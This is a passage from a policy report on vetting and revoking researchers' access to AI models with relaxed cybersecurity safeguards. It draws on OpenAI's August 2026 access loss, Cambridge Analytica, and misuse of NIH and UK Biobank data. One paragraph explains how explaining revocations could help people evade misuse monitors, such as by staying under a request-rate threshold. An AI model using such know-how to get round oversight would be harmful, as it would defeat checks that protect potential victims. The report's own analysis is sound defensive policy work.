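- a chance to answer them
- a reviewer who didn't make the first decision
- a time limit

A chance to respond to a revocation does little for researchers who aren't told the reasons for it, because they have to guess what to deny. Without a time limit, a review could take a year, which is too long to help someone with a three-month project.

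Fairness requires more procedure when the stakes are higher. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed what a person would lose, how likely a mistake was, how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government. The Court let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because recipients could respond in writing first and get the hearing afterwards.

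### What the law requires of companies

The US constitutional right to due process binds governments, not private companies. A researcher who loses access to a company's model must therefore rely mostly on the contract, which the company usually wrote.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company suspend an individual's account if the user breaks its rules, if the law requires it, or if the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. The last ground doesn't require wrongdoing by the user. Users can appeal to OpenAI's support team. If that fails, they generally have to try to settle the dispute informally for up to 60 days, then go to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The terms also exclude lost profits and cap damages at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If the cap is enforceable, a freelancer who pays $20 a month and loses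 a $10,000 client could recover at most $240.

Organizations in OpenAI's cybersecurity program can have even less protection. Under the program's addendum for business customers, OpenAI can take any action it deems necessary "in its sole discretion", including ending access without a refund. The customer must cover third-party claims if someone uses its credentials in breach of the addendum, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

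A customer with a separate contract may get better treatment when its access is revoked. When OpenAI decided to cut off the coding tool Cursor, it gave a public reason and about eleven weeks' notice. But The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) points out that Cursor has roughly a million paying users who had no part in the dispute.

Individuals in Europe have somewhat stronger protections. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* require the company to act "reasonably and objectively", and to make reasonable efforts to warn people before terminating their accounts, unless it believes that continued access would do damage. Users can also sue in their local courts. For business use, the same terms apply California law and send disputes to the courts of San Francisco. A freelance security tester in Lisbon may therefore have weaker rights than a hobbyist in the same city.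 *Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm* describes unfair-terms law as one attempt to limit platforms' contract terms, but the main EU law of this kind protects consumers, so it may not help the freelancer either.

Data protection law could help researchers who lose access. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that lets software alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone must generally let that person contest it and have a human review it. It isn't clear that losing access to a cybersecurity tool is a significant enough effect, or that software alone makes the decision. The GDPR also lets people request a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. This right is narrower but easier to use, because it doesn't depend on how the company made its decision.

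When a regulator or agency revokes access, its decision is subject to administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court can usually review whether the agency followed its own rules and heard the person affected. The law is less clear when a company and a government decide together, as Anthropic and the US government do for new applicants to Specialized Access. The company could argue that administrative law doesn't bind it, and the government could argue that it only gave advice.

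### The August 2026 loss of access

Around August 19, 2026, approved users of Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, complained on the company's forum that they had lost access. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported passing verification on August 11 and losing access on August 19, and another reported having access for only one day. Several said they had received no notice and found out only when OpenAI's site prompted them to start verification, as if they had never applied.

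In the thread, OpenAI blamed a technical issue that had affected "a limited set of users". It said they would have to verify their identity again and that it had emailed them instructions. On its help page, OpenAI called the problem "our error" and apologized, but warned that it would judge the new applications under its current requirements and that reapplying might not restore access.

Some users reported that the new check rejected them or wouldn't start, and at least one said it shut them out after a third failure. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a post by a user who had used the program for more than a month. According to the post, support staff confirmed that a fault had ended the user's access and advised reapplying. When the new check found the user ineligible, staff said they couldn't restore the old result or change the new one, which they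 called a "definitive eligibility result".

OpenAI said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. This could mean that the original fault had approved people who should have failed, in which case some of the later rejections were correct. Or the second check may have been broken too, as the users mostly assumed.

The forum posts don't show which explanation is right. Roughly a dozen people complained, but OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had removed, and users who got their access back quickly had little reason to post. Users also couldn't see why they had failed, which was a problem whichever explanation is right, because neither they nor anyone else could tell an honest person rejected by mistake from an impostor who had finally been caught.

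### No retries, no appeals

OpenAI's rule against appeals was already causing trouble. In the undated thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained of being rejected repeatedly even though the identity check by Persona, OpenAI's contractor, seemed to have succeeded. The researcher had passed Anthropic's verification at once, and suspected that accidentally applying to the organization program had caused the problem. An OpenAI support employee replied that the company couldn't override or explain the result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The August help page had the same rule.

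In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user had recorded the data that OpenAI's site sent during the check. It showed that the account was eligible but verification had failed. The user accepted that both could be right, and asked only whether OpenAI had compared its stored "failed" result with Persona's final result. By the user's account, several support agents replied that appeals weren't available.

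This user wanted to know whether OpenAI had recorded its judgment correctly, which is different from appealing to have the judgment reconsidered. A company can check its records even if it refuses every appeal. If the user lived in the EU, the GDPR's right to a copy of personal data would probably cover much of this request, and OpenAI would normally have a month to respond.

On paper, the rule also gave people accused of misconduct a better remedy than people who lost access through OpenAI's mistake. Users banned for breaking OpenAI's policies have been able to appeal since November 2023, according to Bai (2023), in *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*. OpenAI can also warn users before it acts, as its *Why did I receive a warning about my account* explains. But the Daybreak users still had their ordinary accounts, so they had no ban to appeal.

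Users thought staff sometimes made exceptions. A post in *Problem with verification on platform* mentions a similar no-retry rule for OpenAI's API, and a case that support staff resolved anyway after a public request. Informal exceptions favor people who complain loudly and know where to complain.

In a later version of its help page, OpenAI no longer rules out retries and appeals, and lets users try again if the system offers another attempt. According to the page, users who lose access over a security setting or subscription plan get a notice showing which requirement changed, and can fix the problem and reapply. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1 to register a hardware security key, a month longer than it had first announced. But support staff still can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and OpenAI describes no way to appeal to anyone else.

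### Anthropic and the Digital Services Act

Anthropic's terms for the Cyber Verification Program are shorter. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". The page doesn't list grounds, promise notice or describe an appeal. Because it can narrow a grant, Anthropic could move a user to a lower tier instead of removing them. When the program changed in October, existing members kept their access without a new test like the one OpenAI's users faced in August. There appears to be no public record of Anthropic withdrawing a grant, so it may treat users better than its terms require.

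The Digital Services Act has the most formal procedure. Under Article 40(10), the national regulator that approved a vetted researcher can end their access only if an investigation finds that they no longer meet the conditions for approval. The regulator can start the investigation itself or act on information from others, presumably including the platform. Before ending access, it must let the researcher respond to its findings and to the planned termination.

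This prevents a platform from removing a critic on its own authority. But Article 40(10) sets no deadline and doesn't require a second official to review the decision, although a researcher can challenge a regulator in court. It also doesn't provide for emergency suspension, which could be a problem if a researcher were leaking private data. No application had succeeded by mid-September 2026, so the procedure was still untested.

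The table compares published terms and, for August, what OpenAI and its users reported. "Not described" means the public terms don't mention the element, though a company may provide it in practice.

| Case | Notice | Reasons | Chance to answer | New reviewer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, August 2026 | Email, which some users said came after the loss | A technical issue, but none for failing the new check | Reapply or reply to the email | Not described | Not described |
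| Daybreak Blue, current terms | Revocation notice | Given for security and plan problems, not for failed verification | Fix the problem and reapply | Not described | Not described |
| Ban from an ordinary OpenAI account | Email, with advance warning in some cases | Not guaranteed | Appeal | OpenAI's own team, not necessarily a new person | "As promptly as possible" |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
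| Vetted researcher under the Digital Services Act | Before access ends | The regulator's findings | Before access ends | A court | None in Article 40(10) |

Users banned from ordinary OpenAI accounts can appeal through a link in the ban email or an online form, and OpenAI asks them to include any context that might explain their usage.

### The case for fast, unexplained revocation

A company can't give an attacker a week's notice before revoking access. If someone starts using an approved account to break into a hospital, they could do more damage with every hour of access, and a warning would give them a reason to hurry. The possible damage is also growing. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

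Giving reasons for a decision can also help people evade controls. If a company tells a banned user that its monitor reacts to more than 50 exploit requests an hour, the user can open a new account and stay below that limit. Explaining exactly why a passport image failed would help a forger make a better one. A company may also need to withhold its reasons to protect a source, such as a victim who reported the attack, or because the police have asked it to.

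These arguments justify withholding some details but rarely justify giving no reason. A company can tell a user that it suspects someone else is using the account, or that the name on an ID doesn't match the application, without revealing how its monitor works. The user can then send useful evidence. An impostor also learns a little from this, though probably less than from several failed attempts.

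Revoking access quickly matters mainly when someone is actively misusing it. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the users it removed in August were attacking anyone. It could have let them keep Daybreak Blue for a week or two while they verified again, as it later did with the deadline for hardware keys. The best defense of removing them first is that OpenAI may have feared the fault had let in impostors, but it didn't say so.

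### Suspending first and reviewing soon

A company can address most concerns on both sides by suspending access at once and reviewing the decision within a few days. Suppose Inês Duarte, the invented researcher who studies infusion pumps, has approved access, and the company detects requests from her account about how to get into a bank's payment system. It suspends the account within minutes and tells her that it has seen requests outside her approved project. She replies that she was asleep and that her laptop is missing. Someone who didn't make the first decision reads her reply, checks the login records and restores her access with a new key.

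Suppose monitoring flags 100 approved accounts in a year and five belong to attackers. If the company suspends all 100 and never reviews them, and each honest user would otherwise have had six more months of access, the 95 honest users lose about 17,000 days in total. If it reviews every case within three days and restores all the honest users, they lose at most 285 days. Because the review happens after the suspension, it gives the attackers no extra time before they are suspended.

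The risk is that the reviewer will believe an attacker. Let *B* be the benefit of restoring one honest user, *H* the harm from restoring one attacker, and *r* the share of attackers whom the reviewer wrongly restores. The reviews are worthwhile if 95*B* > 5*rH*. If the reviewer wrongly restores one attacker in ten, this holds as long as the harm is less than 190 times the benefit. But if the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the reviews are worthwhile only if the reviewer wrongly restores fewer than about one attacker in fifty.

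Quick review is therefore better suited to a tier like Daybreak Blue, which relaxes safeguards only modestly, than to a model that writes working exploits. When a researcher loses access to the more dangerous model, the company could restore a lower tier within three days and take longer to decide on the remaining access. Duarte could then at least keep reviewing code while she waited.

Reviewing suspensions would take little work. At two hours each, 100 reviews a year would take 200 hours. The work would grow quickly if users could demand a new review after every rejection, so the company could allow one review per suspension and require new evidence for another.

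### Independent review

None of the company programs has a reviewer from outside the company. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that people who test AI models for dangerous behavior should have access to one. Their work can look exactly like misuse, because testing whether a model will help make a weapon requires asking it to. A company that bans people for such questions may stop safety research by accident, and the fear of a ban can deter researchers from starting.

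Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Independent reviewers would judge which researchers qualify, so a company couldn't choose only friendly evaluators. Researchers who lost their accounts anyway could appeal through a transparent process.

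*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for the flaws researchers find, agreed rules of conduct for researchers, company disclosure programs with legal protection, and a shared center to pass each report to every developer it affects. These measures could also help in a dispute over a suspended account, since a report filed under agreed rules before the suspension is good evidence of honest intent.

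A blanket promise not to suspend researchers would be reckless for models with relaxed safeguards, because an attacker might pose as a researcher. Independent review is easier to apply to these programs. An outside reviewer could see the company's evidence in confidence and tell the researcher only the general reason, which would largely avoid teaching people how to evade detection. Reviewers would need security training and fast access to logs, and some companies would worry about showing customers' prompts to another organization.

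Companies have adopted the legal part of the 2024 proposal more readily than the technical part. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to some research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to use outside reviewers when deciding whether to withdraw trusted access.

European law already requires something similar for online platforms. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users can challenge some moderation decisions through the company's internal complaints system, and it mentions out-of-court settlement. Coimisiún na Meán's *How can I dispute a platform decision?* says certified outside bodies review such disputes for free or for a nominal charge, and users can still go to court. But these rules concern content moderation, so they probably don't cover losing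 Daybreak Blue over a failed identity check.

The European system also depends on companies' cooperation, because the outside bodies' decisions aren't binding. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, complained that platforms, especially YouTube, weren't cooperating enough (AFP, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, 2025). A reviewer for trusted access programs would therefore need a contract that requires the company to hand over its evidence promptly and to follow the reviewer's decision unless it can show that restoring access would be dangerous.

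## The Cambridge Analytica case

Revoking access does little good if a researcher has already copied valuable material and given it to someone else. This happened at Facebook in 2014 and 2015, when Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, supplied data on about 30 million Americans to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The official records don't support the common claims that Facebook entrusted the data to a vetted academic, or that Cambridge Analytica used it to swing the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election.

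### How the data got out

Kogan had an academic relationship with Facebook. In 2013 the company gave his lab datasets on friendships between countries and on the use of emojis. They contained only totals and averages, so he couldn't identify anyone from them. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Kogan told British members of Parliament that Facebook first sent him data by email without a signed agreement. That was lax, but Cambridge Analytica's data came from a different source.

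The data came through the Graph API, an interface that let outside developers build apps for Facebook. Developers didn't have to be researchers. An app could collect data about its users and also about their friends, unless their privacy settings prevented it. Aleksandr Kogan built one for his lab in 2013. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), he estimates that 5,000 to 15,000 people logged in through it for academic studies, which his university's ethics committees had approved.

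In early 2014 SCL Elections, the British company that mostly operated under the Cambridge Analytica brand, wanted to predict American voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked. It first discussed using a large dataset belonging to David Stillwell, another Cambridge academic. He refused because of data protection concerns, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Kogan offered to collect new data instead.

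Kogan's app was valuable because it predated a change in Facebook's rules. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would no longer be able to collect data on users' friends. New apps had to comply at once, but existing ones had a year to adjust. This made Kogan "an appealing partner", according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019).

On May 29 Kogan incorporated a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and six days later it signed a contract with SCL. He renamed the app and replaced its academic terms with ones that let GSR sell the data. A survey company then paid people a few dollars each to answer a personality questionnaire and log in to Facebook through the app. Half of them initially refused to share their Facebook data, so the survey was changed to include a promise not to download "your name or any other identifiable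 information". The FTC calls this promise false because the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which can be used to find their profile.

Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train a model that could predict personality from likes alone. He could then score the participants' friends, who had not answered any questions. GSR matched the scores to American voter records by name, birth date and location.

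About 300,000 people used the app. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide, or about 290 for each user. Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million people, though this number is sometimes wrongly given as 87 million. Most accounts call the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Kogan says that this was a later version, which only a few hundred people used and which didn't supply data to SCL.

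SCL paid for the survey, which cost about $800,000 by Kogan's account, and later paid GSR at least £200,000 for more data. The last transfer was in May 2015. GSR also gave data to Eunoia, a company founded by Christopher Wylie, who had helped arrange the project for SCL and later became a whistleblower. Kogan says Eunoia got all the page likes, while SCL got only about 4%.

### Promises of deletion

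The SEC (2019), the US stock market regulator, accused Facebook of misleading investors about the deal. According to the SEC, Facebook learned of the deal from a Guardian article on December 11, 2015. Within days, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed that he had handed over personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the scores and told Kogan to delete everything the app had collected. Cambridge Analytica replied that it had deleted what it received.

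In June 2016 Kogan certified that he had deleted the data, but he also disclosed that he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays and some likes in addition to scores. This contradicted what he and the company had said in December. Facebook didn't get a similar certificate from Cambridge Analytica until April 2017, and didn't tell the public until March 2018. According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees had known that Kogan broke Facebook's rules. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Hunton's *Facebook to Settle with SEC for $100 Million*.

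When asked what Facebook had done to check that he had deleted the data, Kogan answered, "None." He thought an audit would have been futile, because a dishonest person could hide the data on a hard drive under a mattress. A careful cheat could do that, but Cambridge Analytica doesn't seem to have been careful. The ICO (2020) reported in its final letter to Parliament about the case that the company's staff deleted more data in April 2017, including a database called "kogan_import". This was more than a year after the company first said it had deleted everything from Kogan. An auditor with access to the company's servers in 2016 would probably have found a database with that name.

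### What the regulators found about its use

In 2018 the ICO reported that Cambridge Analytica had used some of the data to target voters during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Two years later it said it understood that the company had used some of the data in political campaigning, but only suspected that this included the presidential election. It couldn't determine whether any specific data from GSR had been used in any specific part of a campaign. Kogan believed that Ted Cruz's campaign had used the data but thought it unlikely that Donald Trump's had.

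The ICO also concluded that Cambridge Analytica could not have used GSR's data in the Brexit referendum, because the data it received was about American voters. Some newspapers and politicians took this to mean the company had been cleared. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was a limited reply to a committee's questions and did not clear anyone of wrongdoing in general. The objection is fair, since the ICO had found very serious breaches of data protection law and would have fined the company if it hadn't already collapsed.

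The data may also not have been very effective. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica relied mainly on common, freely available software, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people, and that some of its own staff were skeptical. Kogan estimated that his scores were right on all five personality traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. He had an obvious interest in playing down the harm, but the ICO's evidence also suggests that the predictions were weak. Even useless predictions would not excuse taking the data, because the friends had never agreed to take part.

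The American findings are limited in a different way, because no one tested them at a hearing. Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission* that the FTC accepted the facts in its complaint because Cambridge Analytica never answered it. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled with the FTC and had to destroy the data and anything derived from it. Facebook paid the ICO £500,000, the maximum under the old law, and agreed to a $5 billion penalty in a related FTC case.

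### Which checks would have caught the transfer

The table applies the usual vetting checks to Kogan's app. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence above and below.

| Check | What happened | Would it have caught the transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Kogan registered the app under his own account | No |
| Affiliation | Facebook required none, but he had one | No |
| Ethics review | The university reviewed only his academic work | Only if it had covered his company |
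| Proposal review | Facebook refused him longer access but left the app running | Only if he had named his customer, or if refusal had ended his existing access |
| Conflicts of interest | No check on record | Only if repeated after he founded GSR |
| Monitoring | Facebook didn't question the app's new name and terms | Probably |
| Audit of deletion | None | No, but it could have found surviving copies |

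Kogan would easily have passed the identity and affiliation checks. He was who he said he was, held a Cambridge post, had publications, and had already worked with Facebook's researchers. His post may have made the project look more respectable, since the ICO looked into his use of Cambridge credentials "to lend support to his actions".

The ethics committees never saw the commercial project because Kogan ran it through GSR. He testified that the university oversaw only academic work and had no real way for a company to seek ethics approval. But he also planned to use the data in his research, and GSR gave his lab an anonymized copy. A rule requiring committee approval before researchers collect any data they hope to use academically would have closed this gap.

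The university had a chance to notice. Stillwell wouldn't sell his dataset, but according to Kogan, Stillwell and a colleague offered to make the personality predictions for $500,000, and SCL dropped them over the price. The head of their research center then complained to the university about Kogan, and SCL wrote to the university in his defense in June 2014. By Kogan's account the dispute was about money, but it meant that university officials had heard of the project about 18 months before Facebook learned of it from a newspaper.

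On May 6, 2014, Kogan asked Facebook to let him keep his extended access for research after the grace period ended. Facebook reviewed the request and refused it because, according to the ICO, it would have broken Facebook's terms, but the company let the app keep collecting data until then. Kogan signed the contract with SCL four weeks later. In a fuller review, reviewers might have asked who was paying for the work, but he could have described only the academic part. A conflict check when he created the app in 2013 would have found nothing, because GSR didn't exist yet.

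Monitoring had the best chance of catching the misuse. Kogan changed the app's name, description and terms, and testified that to do this "you just save changes." The new terms, which allowed GSR to sell the data, stayed up for at least a year and a half without comment from Facebook. The app also grew from at most 15,000 users to at least 200,000 in one summer. Either the new terms or the growth would have been a good reason for Facebook to ask Kogan what he was doing. Wylie told the committee that Facebook had slowed the app down in July 2014 because it was taking so much data. Kogan denied this and said that Facebook had denied it too.

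Facebook could also have prevented most of the harm without investigating anyone. Kogan collected the data during the year that Facebook gave old apps to adjust to its new limits. If Facebook had applied those limits to every app at once, he would have got data on about 300,000 people, who had at least clicked a button to agree. Facebook could also have withheld names. The FTC says the project would have had little value to Cambridge Analytica if GSR couldn't match the scores to actual voters.

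Facebook failed mainly by not learning the app's new purpose and by losing control of the data after releasing it. Screening Kogan more carefully would have done little to prevent either failure.

### The effect on other researchers

Facebook's response also affected academics who had nothing to do with the deal. By Kogan's account, after the Guardian article Facebook threatened to pause his lab's unrelated datasets until he resolved the dispute, which worried him because his students' publications depended on them. It later made him delete those datasets too. By November 2018, Facebook had suspended many apps linked to academics at Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, including the one Stillwell had used to build the dataset he wouldn't sell.

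Researchers can reasonably object that such measures punish the wrong group. The data came through an interface open to developers in general, so closing academic programs would not have stopped others from mining the platform in the same way. Kogan testified that thousands had done so.

Still, the case partly supports the platforms' argument that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Kogan relied entirely on Wylie for legal advice, and Wylie was working for Kogan's customer. Stillwell's app also had a reported data breach. The ICO suspected that data protection problems were widespread in universities, and questioned whether universities kept academic work separate enough from their staff's companies. It sought better rules inside universities, making 42 recommendations after auditing the Psychometrics Centre and persuading the body that represents British universities to set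 up a working group on research with social media data.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose Inês Duarte, the invented researcher who studies infusion pumps, gets access to a model with relaxed safeguards, then founds a consultancy and uses her account to answer questions for a client who would never have been approved. Her name, post and publications are still genuine. A company could guard against this by requiring her to report new business interests and asking her about any sharp change in how she uses the model.

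An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers is in a better position than Facebook was. It can log what Duarte asks, and her requests may reveal their purpose, whereas downloading people's likes looks the same whether they are for a psychology paper or a political campaign. The company can also cut off her access, and her client then loses the model too. When Facebook acted against Kogan, Cambridge Analytica had received the last of the data about seven months earlier.

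A company can't take back a model's answers, even if it hosts the model. If Duarte has given her client a working exploit, the client can keep using it until someone fixes the flaw. Copied weights are worse, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer's logs or filters. A developer that discovered such a copy would have to rely on the holder's promise to delete it, as Facebook did, though the developer could demand to inspect the servers.

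## Does vetting prevent misuse?

Kogan's transfer of Facebook data shows that a respectable applicant can misuse access, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens. Most access programs report little or no misuse. That could mean that vetting works, that few people tried to misuse the access, or that nobody checked for misuse.

A small program can't show that its vetting works just by finding no misuse. Suppose a program has approved 1,000 users and found none. Even if it detects every case, the true rate of misuse could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. If it detects only one case in ten, the rate could be as high as 30 in 1,000. A program may also admit no malicious users by chance. If one applicant in 500 is malicious, a program that admits 1,000 people without vetting has about a 14% chance of admitting no malicious ones.

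An organization that grants access could learn more by sending fake applicants through its own checks and counting how many get in. This wouldn't measure deterrence, because an attacker who sees that a program requires a passport may never apply. The best available evidence comes from the sharing of sensitive research data with approved researchers, which institutions have done for much longer than companies have run trusted access programs.

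### The Five Safes

Many holders of sensitive data organize their controls under a model called the Five Safes. The UK's Office for National Statistics published it in 2003 with four parts, according to UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. Each part addresses a different question:

- **Safe people.** Can the data holder trust these researchers to follow the rules?
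- **Safe projects.** Is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe data.** Could somebody identify a person from the records?
- **Safe settings.** Does the place where researchers work prevent them from copying or sharing the records?
- **Safe outputs.** Do the results that leave that place reveal anything about individuals?

Vetting covers only people and projects, and the other three parts limit the damage when it fails. At a national statistics office, an accredited researcher typically has to take training, analyze the records in a secure facility, and have staff check the results before taking them out. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the online version, a "trusted research environment", in which researchers run their code where the data is held.

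There appears to be no consolidated public count of breaches by researchers accredited at statistics offices. Even a low count would be hard to attribute to vetting, because these researchers can't take the records out and so have little opportunity to misuse them. Medical data provides a better test of vetting because its holders often let approved researchers download it.

### American genetic data

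The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has demanding rules for access to its controlled genetic data. Applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have their institution's authorization, and explain how they plan to use the data. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) describes how a group of fringe researchers got around these rules.

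In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied to the NIH for data from a study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. He proposed to study differences in brain size and cognitive ability between men and women. His collaborators wanted to compare the intelligence of races, and one of them, a graduate student, had told him by email that a focus on sex would be "a sneaky way" to get the data. The NIH approved the request. In 2019 the group published a paper on ancestry and intelligence, which geneticists criticized for neglecting non-genetic explanations. Pesta denies misleading the NIH.

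The NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data and began an investigation. About a year later, while the investigation was still open, it approved his request for data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which covers more than 11,000 children. In 2021 it suspended him for three years, the most severe penalty it had imposed up to then. His collaborators have continued to publish work that cites the ABCD data.

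When the NIH first approved Pesta, who held the required post, its main failure was not finding out what the project was really for. The second approval was also a vetting failure, because the NIH already had reason to distrust him. ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* likewise blames misleading information in the request. Controls also failed after he gained access. He analyzed the Philadelphia data on a home computer with the graduate student and uploaded some of it to a foreign laboratory without permission.

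Vetting did stop some of the same people elsewhere. British authorities refused Emil Kirkegaard, one of Pesta's collaborators, and his European colleagues access to the country's genetic data because they were "not bona fide researchers". When a race-science group later claimed to have data from UK Biobank, UK Biobank replied that the group was most likely using summary data that anyone can download, which would mean the check had worked. In the United States, the group got around a similar check by finding one eligible colleague.

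Vetting failed in a different way in 2024, when an unidentified researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. The only failure was in admitting the researcher, and a better check of the affiliation would probably have prevented it.

McIntire found at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which NIH data went to the wrong people, was used for an unapproved purpose or was vulnerable to theft. The NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, or about 1,460 for every known incident.

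The true rate of violations is probably higher. According to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the NIH learned of violations from researchers' progress updates, their own admissions or whistleblowers, and didn't proactively audit security measures such as encryption. A researcher who hid a violation could therefore have escaped notice if no colleague reported it.

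Many of the known incidents also involved carelessness. The NIH confirmed 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024, 36 of which involved restricted data, according to MeriTalk. The Stack's *US genetic data access failures are national security risk* reports that seven of the violations involved compromised servers and three involved failures to remove identifying details. At least a quarter of the violations therefore seem to have come from poor security or mistakes, which no check of a researcher's motives would have caught.

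### UK Biobank

UK Biobank checks researchers' backgrounds, compares their names with sanctions lists and requires their institutions to sign a contract. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data stripped of names and addresses. In 2024 it moved nearly all new projects to an online platform and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their own results, and UK Biobank had no system to check whether those files contained participants' records.

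On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on a Chinese marketplace. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, one of them covering all 500,000 volunteers, and linked them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals reported that someone who wasn't registered on the project had exported the data through a registered colleague's account. The third case was still unexplained when UK Biobank's oversight committee published its report in June. The marketplace removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

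If the hospitals' explanations are correct, controls failed after access was granted in the two cases of borrowed accounts. The sellers were never vetted, so stricter vetting of their colleagues would probably have made no difference. However, UK Biobank couldn't verify the explanations, and a hospital might rather blame an unregistered junior than one of its approved scientists.

The report also has a conflict of interest. *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, points out that the committee's secretary was UK Biobank's own general counsel. But the committee's main finding was that UK Biobank had been too slow to police how researchers used the data, which is easier to believe because it embarrasses UK Biobank.

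Honest researchers have also leaked UK Biobank data. Journals often require scientists to publish their code, and some scientists accidentally posted participants' data with it. Cynddl's *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub* reports 110 takedown notices aimed at 197 code repositories belonging to 170 developers. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), told participants there was no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will.

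These leaks were also failures to control data after researchers had access to it. They are few compared with the more than 4,000 projects that had downloaded data by mid-2024, but a single mistake can expose most of the volunteers. More could follow, since about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted their copies when their contracts ended.

There is a fairly strong case here that the lack of known misuse reflects poor detection. UK Biobank's methods of searching for exposed data missed the listings, and an independent expert concluded that it might never have learned of them without the tip. A lack of known misuse doesn't show that vetting works if the data holder learns of misuse only when a stranger reports it.

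### What is known about AI models

No comparable figures appear to exist for AI. Companies publish threat reports about accounts they have caught misusing their models, but they choose which cases to describe and can't describe the ones they missed. The reports also mostly concern ordinary accounts. For example, the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in late 2025 was using a commercial model, so its case doesn't show whether a trusted access program would have kept it out.

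Two incidents came closer to testing a vetted group, but neither is a confirmed case of a verified user misusing a restricted model. In March 2026, attackers stole one of the keys to public models held by METR, one of the most thoroughly vetted evaluators. As with UK Biobank, the danger came from someone other than the approved user. In August, OpenAI removed some verified cybersecurity users after a technical fault, but it didn't say whether the fault had let in any impostors.

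OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish how many verified users they have investigated or banned for misuse. Public reports about restricted models are too few and too selective to show how often misuse occurs. Trusted access programs are also new, so a patient attacker may not have acted yet.

Misuse of a model can be harder to trace than misuse of data. UK Biobank could match the records in a listing to a particular project, but a working exploit doesn't usually show which model helped to write it. The victim of an attack may therefore not know that an approved account was involved. The company that provides the model has a better chance of finding out, because it can search its own logs.

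### The arithmetic of screening

This example uses invented numbers because the real rates are unknown. A program receives 10,000 applications, 20 of them from people who would misuse the access. Its vetting rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones. It therefore rejects 16 malicious applicants and 998 legitimate ones, and admits the other 4 malicious applicants. Fewer than 2% of the 1,014 people it rejects are malicious.

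Whether this check is worthwhile depends on how *H*, the harm from giving access to one malicious user, compares with *B*, the benefit of giving it to one legitimate user. Compared with admitting everyone, the check prevents 16*H* of harm and loses 998*B* of benefit, so it is better if *H* is more than about 62 times *B*. Compared with admitting nobody, it gains 8,982*B* of benefit and causes 4*H* of harm, so it is better only if *H* is less than about 2,245 times *B*.

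| Policy | Legitimate users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Best policy when *H* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 9,980 | 20 | Less than 62 times *B* |
| Use the check | 8,982 | 4 | Between 62 and 2,245 times *B* |
| Admit nobody | 0 | 0 | More than 2,245 times *B* |

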